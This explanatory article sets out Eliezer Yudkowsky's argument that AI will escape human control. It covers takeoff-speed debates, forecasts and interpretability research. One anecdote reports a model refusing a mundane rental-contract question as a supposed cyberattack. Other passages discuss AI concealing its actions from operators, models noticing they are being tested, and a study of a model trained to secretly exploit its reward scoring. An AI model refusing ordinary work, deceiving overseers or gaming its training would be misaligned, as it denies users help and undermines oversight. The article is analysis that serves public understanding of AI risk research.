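# Eliezer Yudkowsky's interview case that AI will outgrow human control

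## Who Yudkowsky is and where he made the case

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher who argues that artificial intelligence will become too capable for people to understand or control, and that human extinction is the likely result. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. He has also argued the case since 2008 on podcasts, in press interviews and in public debates.

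Yudkowsky grew up in Chicago in a Modern Orthodox Jewish family and left school in the eighth grade. In a 2018 podcast, transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*, he told Harris, a neuroscientist and author, that he had lacked the stamina for a whole day of classes and had taught himself instead. He expected to go into evolutionary psychology or neuroscience, then discovered probability and decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. He calls himself a decision theorist, but many people know him for LessWrong, the website on human rationality that he founded in 2009, or for his long Harry Potter fan fiction novel.

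His ideas have entered the academic literature even though he has no degree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on his work for the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discuss his proposals in their standard AI textbook. He has lost money on at least one forecast by underrating AI. He told Harris that he had bet against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, before it beat the human champion.

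### How AI systems are made, and what the terms mean

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how engineers make modern AI systems. Such a system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. The function's behavior depends on numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Engineers start with random weights and let a training program adjust them, rather than choosing them by hand.

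For a language model the first stage of training is a guessing game. The program feeds the network a stretch of text without its next word, and the network outputs a probability for every word that might follow. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) If the network gave the true next word a probability *p*, its error, or loss, is −log *p*. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02. The loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Calculus shows, for each weight, which way a tiny change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a small step in that direction:

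new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the network further on whole answers or tasks. Human raters or automatic checks score each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they do not write the weights that result. They can print out every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this in their book, pointing out that when a chatbot threatens a reporter, its developers cannot find and correct a faulty line of code, because the behaviour comes from the weights.

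A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop. A second program carries out the instructions in the model's output, such as running code or opening a website, and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's screen name), a post for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, places the rise of agents in 2025, when products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours. Yudkowsky's best-known interviews date from 2023 or earlier. The AI most listeners knew then was a chatbot that answered questions, so they had to imagine more than listeners do now to picture machines acting in the world.

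Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean something close to the power to get one's way. If a being ranks all possible futures from least to most wanted, he told Harris, greater intelligence lets it push what actually happens further up that ranking. Superintelligence is AI that is substantially better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. *The Problem*, MIRI's written summary of the case, includes economic, scientific and military ability in this (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Yudkowsky told Harris that in an economy built by such an AI, human labour would count for about as much as chimpanzee labour does in ours.

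Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers intend, and is also the name of the research field that works on this. Yudkowsky distinguishes modest versions, such as an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, from ambitious ones, such as an AI that does the right thing in general and brings about a flourishing civilisation. In both cases, he holds, the technical obstacle is getting a chosen goal into the AI at all and keeping it there.

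His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. As far as he knows, he thought of it first, on a mailing list. He rejects the popular version, in which a paperclip factory's AI follows its orders too well, because nobody at a serious laboratory would be foolish enough to give such an order. In his own version, the makers try to give the AI a sensible goal but fail, and it ends up with a more or less random one. The paperclip stands for any outcome that would look worthless even to a very broad-minded observer.

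### The interviews and debates

The main ones, in order of date:

- 2008, Bloggingheads.tv, a video conversation with the science journalist John Horgan. By Horgan's own account it went badly, because he took Yudkowsky for a follower of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
- Mid-2010s, *Scientific American*. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, tried again with a question-and-answer piece. It contains Yudkowsky's clearest short statement of when self-improving AI would take off and when it would fizzle.
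- 2018, Sam Harris's *Waking Up* podcast. This is the most careful of the spoken interviews on definitions, and the source of several of those above.
- Late 2021, a series of text discussions with other researchers, among them Richard Ngo, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, which MIRI published. Here his opponents were specialists.
- February 2023, *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency podcast. He gave its listeners a bleak and unguarded version of his view, and a run of further invitations followed.
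- March 2023, Lex Fridman's podcast, where he dwelt on the claim that people will get no second attempt at aligning a superintelligence.
- April 2023, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel spent about four hours proposing reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and Yudkowsky answered them one after another.
- May 2023, *EconTalk*, with the economist Russ Roberts, who pressed him on how a program that produces text could come to have goals.
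- September 2025, *Hard Fork*, the New York Times technology podcast, where he put the book's case to a general news audience.
- September 2025, a four-hour debate with the computer scientist Mark Miller, which Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025) reposted that month. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that forbids anyone to build superintelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation, Miller replies that a pause would make a single all-dominating AI more likely, which is the outcome he fears most.
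- October 2025, Ezra Klein's podcast. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) picks out his account of the money: companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to sell employers a cheaper substitute for staff, and $20 subscriptions are beside the point.
- October 2025, *Modern Wisdom*, with Chris Williamson, a long explanation for lay listeners of why an AI that bore people no ill will might still kill them.
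- January 2026, a panel of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. In the summary by Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), the philosopher Max More argued that too much caution could itself be an existential danger, while the researcher Anders Sandberg thought that several layers of imperfect safeguards might suffice.
- 2026, a YouTube debate, with Liron Shapira as moderator, against an anonymous director of an AI lab who kept urging the audience to put disputed points to their own chatbots.
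- August 2026, a 90-minute debate at the ILIAD III conference with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. Their main subject was scalable oversight: methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not check unaided.

### From building friendly AI to stopping

Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up AI, which was the stated purpose of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was called until 2013. Within a few years he came to think that a superintelligence could be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on that problem. It still planned to build a superintelligence, but one that would be "friendly AI". In 2004 he had proposed that a future AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. In a 2008 book chapter he argued that designers must build in goodwill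 towards humans from the start and expect their own designs to contain mistakes.

Yudkowsky still held to that plan when he answered Horgan in the mid-2010s. He wrote that good outcomes would not happen by default, but that people could bring them about through hard work. With enough understanding, a designer could choose, from all possible minds, one that did not want to hurt anybody. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, his answer on AI was a Manhattan Project on an island, where researchers on hedge-fund salaries could work on the problem without publishing results that would help everyone else build AI sooner. He did not propose a ban. He thought no law could delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers, unless he had magical powers or an unshakeable regime.

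By 2023 he had reversed his position on that point. In an article for *Time* he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI shifted towards policy work and public communication the same year, and announced the change in January 2024. At ILIAD III in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving held up a hand to signal strong disagreement.

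Yudkowsky describes the same core danger in his early and late interviews. He was already telling Horgan that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them, simply because it had another use for their atoms. But his view of the remedies has changed. He used to think that research might succeed and that prohibition would fail, and he now puts his hope in prohibition because he has given up on the research succeeding in time. A reader can therefore accept everything he said about the danger in the 2010s and still reject his present conclusion, which also depends on his judgments about how fast the research will progress and what governments can do.

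A change in the technology may explain part of the shift, though this is an inference. He told Horgan that AI was "a software problem", and software can be written on any computer. The systems that worry him today are built in enormous data centres, which governments could find and count far more easily than they could police every computer.

### How far the interviews can be relied on

Podcasts are poorly suited to long deductive arguments. After one lengthy summary by Harris, Yudkowsky agreed with most of it and added that he would normally want a "giant pack of careful definitions" before going through it all, but the conversation moved on without them. Exchanges like this are common, and a "yes" in an interview is weaker evidence of what he thinks than a sentence he wrote himself.

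The transcripts also introduce errors. The first two transcripts of the *Bankless* episode contained enough important mistakes that another listener published a corrected one. For the Irving debate, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, ran the audio through five transcription services, had an AI model merge the results, and then spent about six hours correcting the text by hand. This unusual thoroughness matters because the two men showed how far they disagreed partly by raising and lowering their hands, which gustaf had to put into words. Short notices like those from HOLO and Stellar Moments are good evidence that an event took place and of the positions people took, but they preserve little of the reasoning.

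The written versions are firmer. Horgan's later piece reads as prose composed at a desk, with its conditions stated exactly. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with four colleagues, independently of the book, went up on MIRI's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. It reduces the case to five claims:

1. AI ability has no ceiling at the human level.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to behave as though it has goals.
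3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent catastrophe.

When a speaker in an interview skips a step in the argument, this document or the book usually supplies it. But Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk Magazine*, complained that it doesn't fully explain some of its premises and found it less coherent than its authors' earlier work. Because both texts come from the people making the case, readers can use them to establish what Yudkowsky means but need evidence from elsewhere to judge whether he is right.

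## Why he expects AI ability to grow faster than people can respond

Yudkowsky's argument about speed starts from the first claim in *The Problem*, that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level. He adds that AI research is itself mental work, so a capable enough AI can do it, and that each improvement then makes the AI better at finding the next one. He concludes that people will not have enough time to notice a problem, understand it and fix it.

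### From human ability to self-improvement

Bensinger and colleagues support the claim about ceilings mainly with board games. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. In three days, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned only by playing against itself, went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human. The rest of their case is about hardware. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains.

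Yudkowsky took a further lesson from AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess as well as Go. In MIRI's transcript of the 2018 Harris interview, he repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that AlphaZero's important victory was over human programmers. They had spent years writing specialized chess code, and AlphaZero matched and possibly surpassed it in a day.

Go and chess are unusually favourable cases for rapid AI progress, though, because their rules are complete, a program can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a definite result. Someone has to test a new drug or training method in the real world, which takes time however fast the machine thinks. The transistor comparison is also loose, because a neural network needs an enormous number of switching operations to produce one word. Still, the examples make it hard to defend the idea that machines will stop at the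 human level just because it is ours. Yudkowsky agreed with Harris that AI at exactly the human level in every skill was a mirage. A program that matched people at everything else would still be far better than them at arithmetic.

The idea that such a machine would improve itself predates Yudkowsky. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",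 provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and most of Yudkowsky's work concerns that condition.

Good's reasoning makes it likely that the machine could find some improvements, but they might not keep coming. An AI could use up the easy gains and then need ten times the effort for each new one. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report that MIRI published in 2013. He argued that the whole dispute depends on what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gets by using its present ability to obtain better algorithms, faster chips or more chips.

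He has long compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes slightly fewer than one more on average, but grows without any outside push if each causes slightly more than one. The distinction he drew for Horgan between an AI that takes off and one that fizzles depends on the same threshold.

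Yudkowsky's main evidence in 2013 was human evolution. Our brains are roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced that difference in a few million years, through small steps that each had to bring a net advantage. He inferred that the returns on better brains had not fallen off sharply as brains improved. This evidence is hard to apply to AI because people with essentially modern brains lived as foragers for most of the species' history, so much of what separates us from chimpanzees built up later, through language, writing and trade. Yudkowsky considered the question open, and asked researchers on every side to write down explicit curves for the returns they expected so that historical data could rule some of them out.

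### An illustration of returns

A simple equation shows how much depends on those curves. It is an illustration only, and neither the equation nor the numbers are a forecast by Yudkowsky:

dC/dt = kC^r

Here C is the AI's ability, t is time in years, k sets the general pace, and r measures the returns on reinvestment. If C starts at 1 and k is 1, the solutions are C = (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, C = e^t for r = 1, and C = 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

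| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no limit |

All three curves look alike for the first few months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 0.7 years, which is exponential growth. With r = 1.5, each doubling is shorter than the last, and ability grows without limit as the two years end. Good's explosion is this last kind, which is faster than exponential.

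Nothing real grows without limit, so a curve that heads for infinity is a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity or the time that experiments take, has become the bottleneck. Returns above 1 also don't guarantee an early explosion. With r = 1.1 and the same starting values, the curve reaches infinity in ten years, and halving k makes it twenty. Someone can therefore believe that growth is self-reinforcing and still expect an explosion to take decades.

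### How he describes the growth himself

In interviews Yudkowsky is less definite about speed than his reputation suggests. He says that progress "snowballs" or goes "foom", not that it follows a steady exponential. On *Bankless* in February 2023 he described an AI in a research laboratory that crosses a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. When a host asked how close that point was, he answered, "How the heck would I know?" He said the AI might get there because an investor pays for ten times as many chips, someone invents a better algorithm, or enough tweaks finally make last year's algorithm work efficiently.

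He told Patel much the same thing two months later. He said foom would definitely be under way once AIs were better than people at building AI, and that it could start earlier. Patel asked how long AI would stay at roughly human level before that. Yudkowsky shrugged, and later objected when Patel took the shrug to mean "a while".

Yudkowsky saw several ways AI ability could leap suddenly. An AI might find a way to do without enormous training runs. Someone might improve on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on what came before it, and far more hardware would now be available to run the new design. Or a model might acquire what he called a "master ability", as language was for humans, and many other abilities would follow. He also said that progress might simply stop at GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. He knew of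 no rule against that, but he would not have bet on it. He calls the growth unpredictable and expects a jump at some point if progress does not stall first.

His estimates have moved in both directions. AI advanced faster than he had anticipated between 2015 and 2017, and more slowly than he had feared in 2019 and 2020. GPT-4 was better than he had thought possible from making the same kind of network larger. AI was also staying in what he called a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He said he made that mistake because an endpoint where AI has every ability is easier to imagine than a middle period where it has only some. The mistake matters because people can still study these systems and respond during the middle period.

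He told Harris in 2018 that ten years earlier he would have focused much more on AI self-improvement. AlphaZero had since become superhuman at its games without understanding or redesigning itself, so he now thought an AI might become dangerous with far less self-improvement than he had once assumed.

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on AI ability growing faster than the knowledge of how to align it, even if that growth is slow in absolute terms. With Patel, he moved one hand slowly to show how fast researchers learn from failures, and the other quickly to show how fast ability improves. He told Harris that a careful, aligned version of a powerful AI might take two years longer to build than a sloppy one, and that in those two years nothing would exist to defend people from the sloppy one. That delay would be just as deadly whether the sloppy version took three years to arrive or thirty.

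Slow growth would still help if people could use the time. On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky said researchers could work out how to align AI in fifty years if they had unlimited retries. He doesn't think they will get the retries, and he doubts they would start early enough. He reminded Harris that two years before Enrico Fermi oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, Fermi thought one might be fifty years away, and that one of the Wright brothers was similarly wrong about flight. In 2018, Yudkowsky thought general AI could be two years away or fifty. The anecdotes show that experts can miss something close at hand, but he picked them for that purpose, and many people have correctly said that a technology was decades away.

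### Hanson: the gains would spread

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated these ideas with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. He estimated that the world economy had doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every thousand years or so under farming, and every fifteen years since industrialization. He thought another change of the same kind was plausible, after which the economy might double every few weeks, and that the most likely cause would be software copies of human brains.

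Hanson disputed the idea that one project could do this alone. In earlier transitions the gains spread because neighbours copied the new methods and people traded for what they couldn't make, and no single farm or factory took over the world. He also thought that a capable mind is mostly a huge store of particular knowledge and skill, which many contributors have to build up piece by piece, so a small team with a clever design would still lack it. Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights into design could matter much more than Hanson allowed. He added that no economy has ever been able to rewrite the brains of the people in it, so trends from farming and industry could not settle what an AI that redesigned itself would do.

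Neither man predicted what today's AI would be like. Language models get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, which resembles Hanson's store of knowledge, but they absorbed it through one general training method, so nobody had to enter it piece by piece. Yudkowsky told Patel that he had expected the first true AI to contain several specialised systems, comparable to the brain's visual cortex, but that engineers had reached it first by stacking up more of the same.

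Hanson's objection is strongest against the scenario in which one laboratory's AI overtakes the world in days or weeks, and weaker against loss of control in general. If thousands of competing AIs ran an economy that doubled every month, people might be unable to follow or correct it even though no single AI was in charge.

### Christiano: a weaker version would come first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, shares much of Yudkowsky's worry but disputes that AI ability will grow so suddenly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that if people can build something impressive at one date, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would have been impressive too. World-changing inventions should therefore rarely arrive without earlier versions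 that already matter. Even the Industrial Revolution is hard to find on a graph of British economic output, which looks like a smooth exponential curve.

Christiano had turned this into a test in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". Yudkowsky went through it line by line before they discussed it in September 2021. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Calling this "slow" takeoff is misleading, because doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now.

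With r = 1.5 in the equation above, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before it, so a four-year doubling is followed by doublings of 2.8 years, 2 years, 1.4 years and then 1 year. This is an intelligence explosion, but it passes Christiano's test, with about ten years between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling. Smooth self-reinforcing growth can therefore give plenty of warning. To argue for a takeoff without warning, Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect that growth will jump suddenly or go unnoticed.

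He offered several candidates in 2021:

- Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery and nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. No chimpanzee spacecraft has got a tenth of the way to the Moon.
- AlphaGo contained little that was new in AI, and it broke the trend in Go all the same.
- An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait. One that can hide everything has a reason to act. A small gain in ability could bring a complete change in conduct.
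- Regulation keeps weaker AI from having much economic effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour and not a day gets it to patients no sooner, because the time goes on approval.

He therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until the catastrophe itself, with no boom to serve as a warning.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, so it is no surprise that usefulness jumped when humans came along. Companies do try to make every AI model useful, he said, so its usefulness should climb steadily. He also asked why AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly a great deal, even if they were improving themselves out of sight. Yudkowsky replied that the history of our species still proves that a small change in design can bring wide generality, and that Christiano was treating smooth progress as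 the default without justifying it.

AI has so far reached the world more as Christiano expected than as Yudkowsky did. Each generation of language models followed a weaker one that people already used and paid for, and Yudkowsky conceded part of the point in his remark to Patel about the near-human space. This does not weaken his argument about concealment, which concerns systems that can deceive their operators completely, because a series of useful products is little evidence about such systems. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, so neither man's account of the last stage has been tested yet.

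They also disagreed about how much a warning would help. According to Astral Codex Ten, a gradual takeoff would make the danger obvious before it became catastrophic, giving people time to prepare. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when governments did not scramble to build more vaccine factories even though everybody could see the emergency coming in waves.

### The Olympiad forecasts

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a nearer event on which their predictions differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal by the 2025 contest at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

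In July of 2025, the last eligible year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

Yudkowsky's forecast was modestly better. Under the −log *p* formula used to score a language model's guesses, Christiano's loss is about 2.5 and Yudkowsky's is at most 1.8. The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, though both had thought it unlikely. But it shows how soon AI reached this level, and their main dispute was about how suddenly AI would improve. On that question the Olympiad looks closer to what Christiano expected, because a slightly worse version came first. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on problems for which students get hours.

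### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In 2021, forecasters could only guess at how AI would help improve AI, but researchers have since begun to measure it. The closest outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's blog report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

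They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on an index that combines scores from many tests of AI ability. Anthropic's score on the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain.

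Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The restriction to well-specified tasks also matters, because research includes choosing which problem to work on, which is not a well-specified task. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this restriction, reporting only that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

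Whether a doubled rate means an explosion depends on what the index measures. If the index rises with the logarithm of ability, a steady climb means exponential growth and a steepening climb means faster than exponential growth, which corresponds to r above 1. If it rises in proportion to ability, a steepening climb is compatible with r below 1, where progress speeds up without exploding. Test scores have no natural unit, so they can't settle which reading is right. The equation also has no term for chips and staff bought with investors' money. METR's estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that the feedback loop has started, but much weaker evidence about how far it will go.

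METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published that day, bears on Yudkowsky's doubts about warnings. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Although Anthropic had set the threshold in advance, informed people could still disagree in November about whether its models had crossed it by July.

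### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Its members revised their forecasts three times in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the coding tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months rather than the five and a half he had assumed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

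The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI good enough to replace the world's best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

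The new forecast is largely built on METR's finding, so it does not independently confirm it. Lifland and colleagues translate METR's numbers into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is nearer 1.3, much of the reason for revising the forecast disappears. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Still, all three revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. Yudkowsky told Patel in 2023 that sensible estimates go up and down, and that a person whose estimates keep moving in one direction should jump to where they are heading. By that rule, a large correction in November made more sense than a third small one.

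Other specialists see the same evidence but give much lower odds. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They differed most over what Erdil called a software-only singularity, in which AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data for AI research. This feedback loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

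They disagree about whether r in the equation stays above 1 when better software is the only source of feedback. Erdil thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence that it does. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as how much data a model needs to learn something, to disappear as progress then accelerates. That reply works only if the weaknesses don't hold back the acceleration. METR's estimate doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic's supply of chips changed while METR was measuring.

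Patel reports that the two agreed on more than he had expected, and that neither thought the gap between their odds was huge. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, people have about fourteen more years to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky's conclusion would then depend less on speed than on how much anyone can learn from a neural network whose workings nobody can read.

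## Why he thinks people cannot understand or check what they build

Yudkowsky thinks AI companies do not understand the systems they make, because they grow them instead of designing them. He also thinks people cannot reliably tell good alignment research from bad, so a company that asked an AI to solve alignment would not know whether to believe the answer. MIRI's central prediction depends on this lack of understanding. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". As worded, the prediction would no longer apply if understanding advanced far enough.

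### Grown, not crafted

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe neural networks as "grown, not crafted". An aircraft designer can explain what each part of a wing does and what would happen if it were thicker, because somebody worked that out before anyone built the wing. AI developers can explain their training program this way, because they wrote it, but not the weights it produced. They are more like plant breeders, who choose the parents and the growing conditions and keep the plants that do well, but need not know what any particular gene does.

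The training program scores a network only on its output, so two networks that give the same answers get the same score, however different they are inside. They may still behave very differently on inputs that training never covered. Good behaviour so far is therefore limited evidence about how a network works inside.

Patel suggested that a model that learns from human writing should end up with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer does not become Buffy. His own parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, he said, and he learned to give the right answers without believing them. Patel countered that most children do become what their parents teach them to be, and that training might favour a network that is nice over one that pretends to be, since pretending is more complicated. Yudkowsky answered that the network is trained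 to predict everybody on the internet, switching from one speaker to the next, rather than to be one nice person. No human does this, he said, and whatever does it best need not resemble any of the people it predicts.

Patel then pointed out that if nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, Yudkowsky doesn't know either, and the outcome might be benign. Yudkowsky said he expected the benign version to break down as the systems got smarter, but conceded that his reasoning about what happens inside a very good predictor was not airtight. Patel's objection is fair, because not understanding the weights is a reason for caution but doesn't justify near certainty of disaster. For that, Yudkowsky needs a separate argument about the goals that training tends to produce.

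People also rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could do so because experience had shown them what it did to patients. Testing can substitute for understanding when the tests resemble real use and the failures are small enough to learn from.

Yudkowsky doubts that a failure would be small. In a question-and-answer session after his *Bankless* interview, he asked listeners to imagine nuclear weapons made from a billion pounds of laundry detergent. These weapons spit out gold, presumably more as they get bigger, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate how large that is, and the private laboratories collecting the gold don't want to hear about it.

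The tests also may not resemble real use. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Geoffrey Irving recalled Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and later trained it to write poetry. It still answered factual questions decently, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. When the interviewer suggested that stronger models would not make such a crude mistake, Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently refused to help him with a mundane question about his rental contract, apparently mistaking it for a cyberattack. Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can also suspect that it is being tested, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that models often do.

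### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its weights and internal activity. Yudkowsky approves of them. In the *Bankless* follow-up, he named Chris Olah, who leads this research at Anthropic, as one of the few people in AI whose work is plainly good, even though publishing it might help others build stronger models.

As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely stands for one thing, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each list as a combination of "features". Each feature becomes active for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a rhyme. Researchers can then trace how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

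Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and those led to the answer, Austin. To test this chain, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. This test is much stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of the features, because the researchers predicted how a change inside the network would alter its output.

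They also watched the model add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. That description was wrong, so a developer can't rely on a model's explanation of how it reached an answer.

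The method gave its users satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work. An agent may produce hundreds of thousands of words during one task.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to Yudkowsky's concern in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the automatic scoring that developers use in training. For example, the scoring favored recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams who did not know the aim then tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, the only one without access to the weights or the training data, failed.

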